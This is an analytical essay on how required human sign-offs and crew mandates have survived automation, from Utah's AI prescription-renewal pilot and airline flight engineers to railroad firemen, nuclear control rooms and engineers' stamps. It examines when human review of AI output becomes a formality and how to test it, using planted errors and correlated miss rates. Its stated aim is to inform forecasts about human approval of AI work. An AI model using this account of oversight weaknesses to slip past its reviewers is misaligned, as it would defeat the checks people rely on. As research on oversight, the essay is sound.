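# How required human sign-off has fared in automated professions, and what it suggests for AI research

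## What a required sign-off is and how to tell whether it still works

In Utah, an AI chatbot named Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the first phase of the state's pilot, a licensed physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the chatbot proves safe, physicians will review renewals only after it issues them, and later they will review only a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

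The physician's approval is a sign-off, a step at which a named person must approve work before it takes effect. The rule requiring it is a mandate, which here means any rule that requires a sign-off or a person's presence. By this definition of a sign-off, Utah's ends when the second phase begins. Physicians still review after that, but the patient may already have the pills.

Many occupations still require human involvement even though machines can do much of the work. Airliners still carry two pilots, and engineers still stamp drawings that depend on calculations done by software. How long such rules last, and whether the people still check anything, matters for AI research because approval steps may limit how fast the work moves once machines do nearly everything else. That delay has little benefit unless the approvals stop errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study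 of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which already relied primarily on human evaluation.

### Kinds of mandate and where they come from

A staffing mandate requires a person to be present, such as a second pilot in the cockpit. A signature mandate requires a qualified person to approve a result, as with the engineer's stamp or the Utah physician's approval. A second pilot's wage is the same on a busy flight as on a quiet one, and removing that pilot is a change that can be dated. Signing off, by contrast, takes time for each item, so when machines produce more items, the employer must either hire more signers or give each item less time. If the employer gives each item less time, every item can still be signed even though the signers read less of it.

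*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles in AI oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Only the person in the loop gives a sign-off. The same work rates this form of control as the strongest and slowest, and as liable to turn into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve.

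Law is the most visible source of mandates. US state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story on the Utah pilot. More recently, legislators have written such rules with software in mind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world and found that 20 prohibit or restrict decisions a machine makes alone.

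A contract can also mandate sign-off. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic's developer as long as the company keeps to an agreement with safety and privacy terms. The physician's review during the pilot therefore rests largely on that agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, and either the state's AI policy office or the company may end it at any time for any reason. An insurer can likewise require sign-off without legislation by refusing to cover a building unless an engineer approves the design.

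The remaining source is an organisation's own policy, which is the hardest to study because a company can introduce or withdraw a rule by email, without the public record that a statute leaves. After a series of outages at Amazon, The Decoder reported in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, and outsiders cannot establish that it existed.

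### How to measure how long a mandate lasts

How long a required sign-off has survived automation depends on whether one counts from the date a machine could first do the task, the date such machines came into wide use, or the date the rule was written. The answers can differ greatly. Laws that limit prescribing to licensed professionals go back more than 100 years, by Perrone's account. Doctronic launched in January 2026, so when Perrone's story appeared that July, the physician's approval had lasted about half a year from the machine's first use in Utah, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Wide use has barely begun, so counting from that date gives almost no time at all.

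The first of those dates is probably the right one to use for AI research, since the forecast is about how long people stay in the process once a machine could replace them. It is also the hardest to determine, because a demonstration, a regulator's permission and a long record of safe use could each serve as proof that a machine can do the job, and they may come years apart. The point is still in dispute in Utah, where 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce declined, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

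For a mandate still in force, we know only a minimum duration, and an average that leaves such mandates out will be too short. Suppose two mandates ended after 10 and 20 years and a third is still in force after 60. The average for the two that ended is 15 years, but the average for all three will be at least 30.

Some mandates end in stages rather than on a single day. An earlier report in Fortune (2026) described a threshold for Doctronic under which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the AI may process that category independently, and then review 10% of later renewals. Because this threshold depends on the number of renewals rather than on time, sign-off on every renewal would end sooner for commonly prescribed drugs than for rare ones, and sooner with a faster AI.

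### Substance and formality

A mandate can stay in force for decades without having any effect. A sign-off has substance to the degree that it changes outcomes because the signer can find errors and stop them. It is a formality if people still perform it but it stops few or no errors.

Regulators apply much the same test. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), counts oversight as meaningful when it improves the system's decisions and is more than a procedural formality. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can really influence a decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Under EU guidelines, which Spain's data protection agency quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*,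 an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply machine-made profiles without influencing the result.

In one of the ICO's cases, both conditions exist in a single process. A recruitment tool grades candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager is trained to review all of them. In practice the manager studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a human clicked the button each time. An average over all candidates would hide the lack of real review for the reds, the candidates who might have been graded unfairly.

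Green doubts that better wording would help. He reads the great majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies prescribe, and he concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto the person overseeing the system. This is an empirical claim about people in general. A particular sign-off may work better or worse, and several signs help to tell which.

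Time per item is the easiest measure to collect. A signer who approves 480 items in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, which is too little to check most technical work. But a longer time doesn't prove that the signer checked anything, because someone can spend ten minutes on a document without checking it. Regulators who want substantive review therefore ask for limits on workload. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), for example, includes a maximum quota for each shift.

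A signer also needs independent information, so that they can tell when the machine is wrong without relying on its own account. Data Protection Report (2019), summarising the ICO's earlier advice, gave the example of a recruitment system that scores years of experience while the human reviewer assesses skills that an application form cannot capture. Reviewers who have only the same information as the system tend to rely on its answer. California's privacy regulations, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, include this requirement in their definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

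Reviewers who have the information they need to catch an error may still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. Accepting a reliable machine's answer when there is no evidence against it is sensible and doesn't count as bias. According to the EDPS, the bias can arise because the system's output frames the choice before the human begins to think, and people defer most readily when the data look too specialised for them to question. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This raises the suspicion of bias but doesn't prove it, because the tool may often have been right. One remedy, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists among the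 known interventions, is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Giving them more time would not have the same effect on its own.

Reviewers also need the power to refuse. They may have it formally but not use it because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right, and sometimes they don't have it at all. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the entire system without risk of reprisal.

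### Why approval rates mislead

The figure organisations most often have is the override rate, the share of machine outputs that the human rejects or changes, or its complement, the approval rate. Neither is very informative alone. Suppose two signers review the same 1,000 items, 20 of which contain an error, and neither signer rejects a sound item. The careful one catches 80% of the errors and the careless one 15%. The last row of the table adds a signer who rejects 16 items at random.

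| Signer | Items rejected | Approval rate | Errors stopped | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 16 | 98.4% | 16 | 4 |
| Catches 15% of errors | 3 | 99.7% | 3 | 17 |
| Rejects 16 items at random | 16 | 98.4% | about 0.3 | about 19.7 |

The first two signers have similar approval rates, but one stops 16 errors and the other stops 3. If a signer never rejects a correct item, the approval rate is 1 minus the product of the machine's error rate and the share of errors the signer catches. When the machine errs on 2% of items, the approval rates of a signer who catches every error and one who catches none differ by only two percentage points, and the gap narrows as the machine improves. Override rates alone are also unreliable evidence that a signer is catching errors, because the random rejecter has exactly the same approval rate as the careful signer but stops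 almost none of the errors.

An override rate becomes useful when compared with an estimate of the machine's error rate. A signer who never overrides a machine that errs on 2% of items is not catching its errors. A high override rate does not guarantee quality either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which recommends reading the numbers alongside reviews of individual cases. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human correction should not be in service. Knowing the reasons for overrides also helps, and the ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for organisations that use AI, calls for logging every override with the reason for it.

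Utah's early figures are ambiguous. In a small sample, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the chatbot's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state's procedure sensibly gives every disagreement a further review and a risk score, but that review will not find mistakes that both the chatbot and the physician miss.

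Seeded errors, which a tester plants on purpose to see whether the signer catches them, get around the problem. The tester knows how many there are, so they can measure the catch rate directly. Ten can be enough to distinguish the careful signer in the table, who would catch about eight, from the careless one, who would catch about one or two. Both regulators suggest something similar. The EDPS checklist includes regularly injecting artificial anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, and the ICO offers "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option.

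Planted errors have a weakness of their own, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, puts into mathematical form for software security. Let b be the chance that the machine makes an error on a given item, and t the chance that the checker misses the error if it is there. If the two fail independently on any given item, the share of items on which an error slips past both is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

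where E is the average over all items and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the items that trip up the machine also tend to trip up the checker. People who multiply the two average failure rates and stop there have assumed that the last term is zero. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which is automation bias arriving by another route.

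An organisation can measure the size of the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the planted errors were a fair test. Suppose the careful signer misses 20% of planted errors but 60% of the machine's real ones, perhaps because the real ones look more plausible. The ratio is then 3, and 12 of the 20 real errors in the example get through instead of the 4 expected from the test. The organisation can guard against this by planting mistakes that the machine has actually made, and by having someone re-examine a sample of approved items without seeing the machine's answer.

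## Laws and agreements that kept people on crews, and how long they lasted

In aviation's longest argument over crew size, US regulators, airlines and unions disagreed for more than thirty years about whether a third person in the cockpit made flights safer. They argued from accident counts, lists of instruments and pilots' opinions, and nobody tested the question by planting errors. The dispute left an unusually full record of how a staffing mandate can begin for one reason and continue for another.

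### The flight engineer and the 80,000-pound rule

The first flight engineers were mechanics who travelled with the aircraft. Pan American began carrying them in 1933 on Latin American routes with few repair shops. On its later Boeing flying boats, the mechanics could reach the engines during flight. Domestic airlines mostly kept their mechanics on the ground, according to a 1981 history of crew size in *World*, the staff magazine of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

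After the Second World War, airlines introduced large four-engine aircraft on domestic routes, and pilots complained that two people could not manage the cockpits. The DC-3, the standard prewar airliner, had 188 instruments, levers and switches needing the pilots' attention, and the new DC-6 had 445. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but it included a station for a flight engineer, who handled 395 of them. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted other manufacturers to do the same. A series of fatal crashes in 1947 strengthened the union's case politically. In April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

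An aircraft's weight is a poor guide to how hard its pilots have to work. The weight-based rule requiring flight engineers left out the 73,000-pound DC-4, which had been in most of the accidents, and the FAA historian found no accident among them caused by the lack of an engineer. The rule covered the DC-6, which airlines were already flying with two people. American Airlines asked for an exemption, arguing that the DC-6 had no engineer's station and nothing for an engineer to do. The Board refused, saying that an engineer in the jump seat would still be an extra pair of eyes. But the Board had adopted the rule to relieve pilots of mechanical work, and someone in the jump seat could not reach the controls.

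The Board also left open whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot, so two unions fought over the seat. The pilots' union, ALPA, grew more interested as the arrival of jets neared, because one Boeing 707 could do the work of three DC-7s and pilots feared for their jobs. In 1956 the union resolved that only qualified pilots should fill the crew positions on jets. American had settled with the flight engineers' union, so it avoided a pilots' strike by adding a fourth person to the cockpit who drew full pay and had no meaningful duties. Other airlines did the same, and it took nearly six years and a presidential commission to get back to three-person crews.

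In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule, which had lasted 17 years, and began to set the minimum crew for each new design according to workload. Automation had taken over many of the engineer's tasks, and two manufacturers were already asking the agency to approve jets for two pilots. But the new test applied only to aircraft certified after the start of 1964. The Boeing 727, certified in December 1963, kept its flight engineer, and FedEx did not retire its last 727 until 2013.

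### United's third pilot

The practice continued after the rule was repealed. In 1966 ALPA wrote into its by-laws that all new jets should carry three pilots, except stretched versions of twin-engine types already approved. The next new jet was the Boeing 737, which the FAA certified for two pilots in December 1967. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, Boeing itself required three people, partly because of the union's policy, but the certification record contradicts that account.

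Labour arbitration kept the third pilot on the 737. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, record that federal arbitrators examined the question at United Air Lines between 1968 and 1970. The arbitrators thought that two people should eventually be enough, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. They required three for the next union contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier then accepted three as well. United kept the third pilot until 1981, thirteen years after it took delivery of its first 737, according to the dates in Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

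The third pilot had little to do. He sat in a jump seat that an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so the airline could not give him any duty that the flight depended on. The smaller airlines got rid of the position one by one. An arbitrator allowed Aloha to drop it in 1971, citing the airline's fair weather and light traffic. Piedmont offered its pilots higher pay and shorter hours in exchange for giving it up, and Frontier also negotiated its removal. Wien went through a 21-month strike, which a presidential board settled in 1979. After that, only United and Western still had a third pilot.

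By then, airlines were ordering new fuel-efficient jets, and a third pilot could add $200,000 a year to the cost of operating each one. In August 1980 the FAA certified the first of these jets, the DC-9-80, to fly with two pilots. The pilots' union, ALPA, threatened a nationwide stoppage for March 1981. President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision, and the union promised to accept its findings.

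### What the 1981 Task Force found

The panel had 120 days. Its chairman, John McLucas, had once run the FAA. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf was an Air Force general and former test pilot. They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and had their staff reanalyse the accident data from scratch.

ALPA argued that three-person crews were safer than two-pilot crews, though it did not claim that two-pilot crews were unsafe. It said that flights often produce moments when two people have all they can handle, and that a third could take some of the load, watch for other aircraft, and help if a pilot collapsed. J. J. O'Donnell, the union's president, compared the third pilot to the backup systems that manufacturers build into aircraft, which are useful because they are redundant. The union also doubted that automation was as reliable as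 manufacturers said, and objected that the FAA's tests counted physical tasks but not mental strain. It conceded that the third person might become unnecessary with better air traffic control and fewer distractions. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a crew member with too little to do gets bored and distracts the others.

Both sides had money and jobs at stake, but the panel believed the safety concerns were sincere. It also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

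The panel's own accident study covered scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Federal investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of the 230 accidents.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
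| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. The bottom row favours three-person crews, but the panel considered rates per departure more meaningful because the two-person aircraft flew shorter trips and most accidents happen near airports. To control for aircraft type, the panel also compared 737s flown by two people with 737s flown by three, and found no significant difference.

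Boeing and the FAA had both reported significantly lower accident rates for two-person crews, but the panel didn't accept either result as proof that two-person crews were safer. When it reapplied the FAA's own criteria for excluding irrelevant accidents, it removed 50 more accidents and the difference disappeared. The panel trusted Boeing's data but not the conclusion drawn from it, because in many of the accidents a third person would have had no time to act or could have told the captain nothing new.

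The union's best evidence came from incidents, which are far more common than accidents. In voluntary reports to NASA, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. McLucas and colleagues analysed 282 such reports and found the same pattern. They set the finding aside because nobody verified the reports, many did not give the crew's size, and no matching difference appeared in accidents or rule violations. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because with only 74 crew-related accidents in a decade, a modest benefit from a third person could easily have gone undetected.

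Two of the panel's figures come close to measuring what the third person caught. When three-person crews reported a near-collision that they had noticed in time to evade, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about the share expected for any one of three people looking out, and one of the pilots might have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway. In 12 landing accidents involving three-person crews, the third person had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two. This figure understates how much the warnings helped, because a flight saved by a warning would not appear in a list of accidents.

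In a 1969 study by United and ALPA, the third crew member on the 737 spotted more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot, but the crews knew what was at stake and the panel gave the result little weight. ALPA asked for simulator trials of new aircraft with both crew sizes, which might have settled the question. The panel refused, saying that differences in training, experience and personality would obscure any effect of crew size.

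The panel concluded unanimously that safety did not justify a third person on the DC-9-80, or on the Boeing 757 and 767 as designed. By then, two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, with a record statistically indistinguishable from that of three-person jets. The panel had in effect asked defenders of the third crew position to show a benefit, and they could not, though this does not prove that the third person contributed nothing.

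On August 13, six weeks after the report, United's pilots ratified a contract allowing two-person crews on the 737. Both the report's findings and competition gave them reasons to yield. Congress had deregulated the airlines in 1978, and a union official at United said the extra pilot was putting the company at a disadvantage. It's hard to say which mattered more, though the pilots had held out for years against a similar conclusion from the FAA.

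### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Railroads had the same dispute earlier. A steam locomotive needed a fireman to tend the fire and the boiler, but a diesel has no fire to tend. In 1937, while diesels were still rare, US railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on diesels that pulled main-line passenger trains, and on other diesels with more than 90,000 pounds resting on the driving wheels. Several states also had "full-crew" laws that set minimum crew sizes for trains, and some of these laws were older than the diesel. Aviation later used a weight threshold to set crew requirements, as the 1937 agreement had.

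The union argued that a fireman made trains safer because he could watch signals and crossings from the other side of the cab, attend to the engines, and take over if the engineer fell ill. The railroads answered that on freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab as well, and that a dead-man control would stop the train if the engineer let go.

A presidential commission recommended in 1962 that the railroads phase firemen out of freight and yard service. The railroads and the union could not agree on terms, and in August 1963, with a national strike about to begin, Congress imposed binding arbitration. The arbitrators' award that November let the railroads abolish up to 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels. It took effect in 1964, after the courts rejected the union's challenge, and ended the national requirement after 27 years.

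Firemen stayed on crews after the requirement to employ them ended. The award protected those with long service and did not apply to passenger trains. It expired after two years, and the parties disputed its replacement until 1972, when they agreed to phase out most of the remaining jobs as people left and to use the position to train future engineers. A 1985 agreement continued the reduction by attrition.

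Voters ended state crew requirements in California in 1964 and in Washington in 1966. Arkansas kept its laws, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1968 after the railroads challenged them. The Court considered the evidence on safety conflicting and left the judgement to the legislature. Within five years, arbitrators had let the railroads remove most firemen and the Court had let a state require them, though neither had conclusive evidence on whether firemen made trains safer.

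### Elevator operators

Elevator operators are a useful comparison because few laws protected them. No national rule required them, and although local codes and union contracts mattered in some cities, an owner who installed automatic elevators could usually do without an operator.

Even so, operators lasted about 75 years after push-button elevators appeared in apartment houses in the 1890s. Those early elevators could not do the operators' job in busy office buildings, where several cars had to share the traffic. For office operators, it is fairer to count from 1950, when Otis installed the first fully automatic group of office elevators in Dallas. Operators disappeared from most buildings over roughly the next two decades.

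The change was slow partly because replacing equipment that still worked was expensive. Passengers also had to get used to riding alone, and manufacturers installed emergency telephones and prominent stop buttons to reassure them. Strikes gave owners a new reason to want elevators that ran without staff. When New York's operators and other building workers walked out in 1945, tenants could not get to their offices. Thousands of owners decided separately, usually when they modernised a building, that the operator was unnecessary for safety, though no official inquiry had reached that conclusion.

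### The second airline pilot

The requirement for a second pilot has lasted longer than any of these. In 1931 the US government required a copilot on larger airliners and on some long flying days, despite protests from operators who could barely fill their seats. The requirement later became general. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* points out that US design standards for large aircraft are also based on a two-pilot crew. European rules require two pilots on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and on all jets.

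Manufacturers have proposed a partial change called extended minimum-crew operations. One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout. The results appeared in June 2025 in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

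The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, described what two pilots do in a series of normal and abnormal situations, then asked what would change in each if one of them were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry and a large survey. They also ran two experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (the grogginess after waking), and the other in an A350 simulator to study system failures while one pilot was alone.

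Current rules already let a pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes. The proposed solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes, and several problems grow with the time:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to a simulation study that the researchers cite. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not accurate enough to match a human, especially when the incapacitation was partial.
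- Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect on crews' performance, but it had few participants. In the other experiment, most pilots found it difficult to keep to a fixed recovery period when something had gone wrong.
- A pilot flying alone has nobody to check a decision. In one scenario a pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot had come back.
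- Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, and the lone pilot could not leave the seat.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that solo cruising would involve situations in which nobody could demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, but they did not conclude that it is dangerous. They could not judge how well the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. They also found that airlines would gain little economically unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, which the researchers did not expect to happen.

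EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. Its rulemaking will focus on advanced cockpit technology in aircraft that still carry two pilots, and any later reduction in crew would depend on data from those flights. Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had signalled this in its January 2025 safety plan. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 EASA was moving toward specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, including the cockpit.

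In 1981, Reagan's panel asked whether the third person made a measurable difference, and approved the smaller crew when the data were inconclusive. EASA also had inconclusive data, but it kept the larger crew because it was asking whether a smaller one could match it. There are good reasons for this difference. The 1981 panel could look back on 14 years of two-person jets, whereas airlines have no comparable record of flying large jets with one person awake. Moving from three people to two also left somebody to check the pilot. But the two-pilot rule prevents airlines from building up the kind of record that helped to end the third seat, so that evidence will have to come from simulators, cargo flights or smaller aircraft.

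A regulator can evidently require a second person again after decades without one, if the conditions that replaced that person fail. For 40 years the FAA exempted some Cessna Citation business jets, about 1,250 aircraft, from needing a second pilot (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). In September 2026 the agency withdrew the exemption, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with its terms (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). By October the agency was open to restoring single-pilot flights through a new approval process (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). A summary printed with that story also mentions a higher accident rate for single-pilot flights in certain Citations.

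Unions still defend the second pilot with much the same arguments ALPA used for the third. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, one of its leaders, said "one pilot means no backup." ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, added that two pilots check each other's work and share the load in an emergency. The argument is stronger than it was in 1981, because this time the crew would have no spare pilot awake.

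### Train crews and nuclear control rooms

Railroads now face the question of whether trains need a second crew member, the conductor. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, a court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and in 2024 the agency adopted a two-person rule with exceptions. Railroads can apply to use smaller crews by submitting a risk assessment. Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule* reports that a divided federal appeals court has since upheld the rule. The court accepted the agency's safety rationale as reasonable, which is a weaker standard than requiring proof that the second person prevents accidents. The mining company Rio Tinto has run ore trains in Western Australia with nobody on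 board since 2018, on a private line far from most towns.

Nuclear power has the most specific crew requirements. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a table of minimum crews, which requires two senior operators and two operators on each shift at a plant with a single operating reactor. The table has been in force since the 1980s, but the NRC has begun to accept different staffing for new designs when developers provide evidence to support it. NuScale, which designs small reactors, tested operators in simulated emergencies, and in 2021 the NRC accepted its plan for a crew of three to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The NRC's Part 53 framework for advanced reactors, as proposed in October 2024, would extend this approach by having each developer justify its own staffing plan with an analysis of what operators need to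 do. Some designs that rely very little on human action could use operators with a simpler form of licence.

This is close to the experiment that ALPA wanted in 1981 and did not get. It is easier to run for a reactor control room, because a simulator can reproduce most of what operators see and the regulator can test a proposed crew against emergencies the plant must survive.

### Durations and the evidence behind them

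Three of the mandates in the table below have clear start and end dates, and they lasted 19 years on average. Including the second-pilot mandate, which has lasted 95 years so far, raises the average to at least 38. Neither figure is a good forecast, because the sample is tiny and overrepresents long disputes. A requirement that disappeared quietly after two years would have left little to study.

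Safety evidence contributed to most of the decisions but was rarely the only basis for them. The Task Force did the most thorough study of an actual removal, but it could not tell from its data which crew size was safer. The 1965 repeal was based on workload analysis, and the firemen's arbitration relied on disputed testimony about what firemen did. The timing depended more on cost and bargaining. Where a mandate ended, employers had usually been paying for years for a person whose original task was gone, and they eliminated the position when a strike threat, a new competitor or a new contract forced a decision.

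| Mandate | When a machine or smaller crew could do the job | Start | End | Years | Cause of ending, or present status | Safety evidence behind the latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flight engineer, weight rule | 1947, when the DC-6 entered service with two | 1948 | 1965 for new designs | 17 | FAA switched to a workload test | Workload analysis |
| Third pilot on United's 737s | 1967, when the FAA certified the 737 for two | 1968 | 1981 | 13 | Task Force findings, competition and a new contract | Yes: accident and incident data, inconclusive |
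| Fireman on freight and yard diesels, national agreement | 1930s | 1937 | 1964; remaining jobs phased out later | 27 | Arbitration imposed by Congress | Yes, but disputed |
| Office elevator operator, mostly custom | 1950 | No single rule | About 1970 | About 20 from the automatic system | Owners modernised their buildings | No official finding |
| Second airline pilot, US | Not shown for large airliners | 1931 | In force | 95 so far | EASA found equivalent safety undemonstrated in 2025 | Yes: simulators, survey and literature |
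| Two-person US train crew, federal rule | 2018 on a private Australian line | 2024 | In force | 2 so far | Upheld on appeal | A safety rationale, with little comparative data |
| US nuclear control room minimum | 2021 for one new design, with a smaller crew | 1983 | In force for existing plants | 43 so far | Case-by-case staffing for new designs | Yes: simulator trials for the new design |

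## Signatures of engineers, auditors and physicians: what the law still requires

The main legal requirements for engineers, auditors and physicians to sign off on work all remain in force. US states began licensing engineers in 1907, federal law has required audited accounts from companies that offer shares to the public since 1933, and a 1951 federal law limited a class of drugs to patients with a practitioner's prescription. Computers have since taken over much of the calculating, matching and reading behind these signatures, and the range of work that needs a signature has also changed.

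### The engineer's stamp

Wyoming began licensing engineers and land surveyors because of inaccurate maps. Anyone who wanted state water for irrigation had to file a map of the streams and canals involved. Clarence Johnston, who became state engineer in 1903, found that lawyers and notaries were drawing many of these maps, and their errors made the water supply hard to manage. In 1907 the legislature passed a bill Johnston had helped write, which required anyone who publicly claimed to be an engineer or land surveyor to register. *The Professional Engineering Century* (McGuirt, 2007) quotes a letter in which Johnston described "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months. Johnston was judging his own law, but few early licensing laws have even that much evidence to support them.

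Some states began licensing engineers only after a disaster. California created its licensing board the year after the St. Francis Dam failed in 1928, killing more than 500 people by McGuirt's count. Texas followed in 1937, months after a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school in New London. Montana was the last state to pass a licensing law, in 1947. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has lobbied for licensing since the 1930s. According to NSPE's *Professional Regulation*, more than 500,000 US engineers now hold a licence, about 28% of the profession.

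US law requires an engineer to have been in "responsible charge" of the work before stamping a drawing. The model law that state boards share defines this as "direct control and personal supervision", which the National Society of Professional Engineers takes to mean involvement from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has finished them does not meet this standard.

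NSPE's *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023) turns the standard into steps for a professional engineer (PE). The engineer should have input before the work is complete, review the final version, understand where the data came from, and record the assumptions. They must also have the authority to change the design, and on public safety their authority must override their employer's. The stamp then certifies that the work was competent as well as supervised. For a sign-off to have substance, the signer needs information about the work and the power to refuse. These steps provide both, but they don't test whether the engineer would notice an error.

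State law can be looser than NSPE's position. Utah's rules, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, let an engineer seal plans that another licensed professional partly prepared, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. NSPE itself accepts that an engineer may take over a colleague's project midway, but only after reviewing all the calculations and building a complete file. Both exceptions assume that a qualified person did the original work.

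### Design software and AI under the same stamp

When engineers calculated by hand, the person who stamped a beam design could retrace every line of the calculation. A modern structural model may involve many thousands of simultaneous equations, which nobody checks one at a time. Engineers instead check the model's inputs, confirm that the forces at the supports balance the loads, and compare a few results with rough calculations. The stamp's legal meaning did not change when they began working this way.

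Many in the industry expect AI to follow the same course. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade association of engineering firms, interviewed 21 people for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), among them engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Several saw AI as no different from any other engineering tool, with the engineer responsible for checking its results. The institute chose the participants for their experience and did not try to measure how common their views are.

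The comparison with older software has a weakness, because generative AI can do work that a firm would otherwise give to a junior engineer. A structural analysis program solves a problem that an engineer has set up, while a generative AI system can choose the layout, write the calculations and produce the drawings. An engineer who runs the system and reviews its output is in responsible charge if AI is a tool, but if it is closer to a junior colleague, NSPE's position is that seeing only the finished drawings is not enough.

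In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors called AI a tool and said its existing rules were adequate. The board said engineers should review AI output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles, and should not use AI for projects outside their competence.

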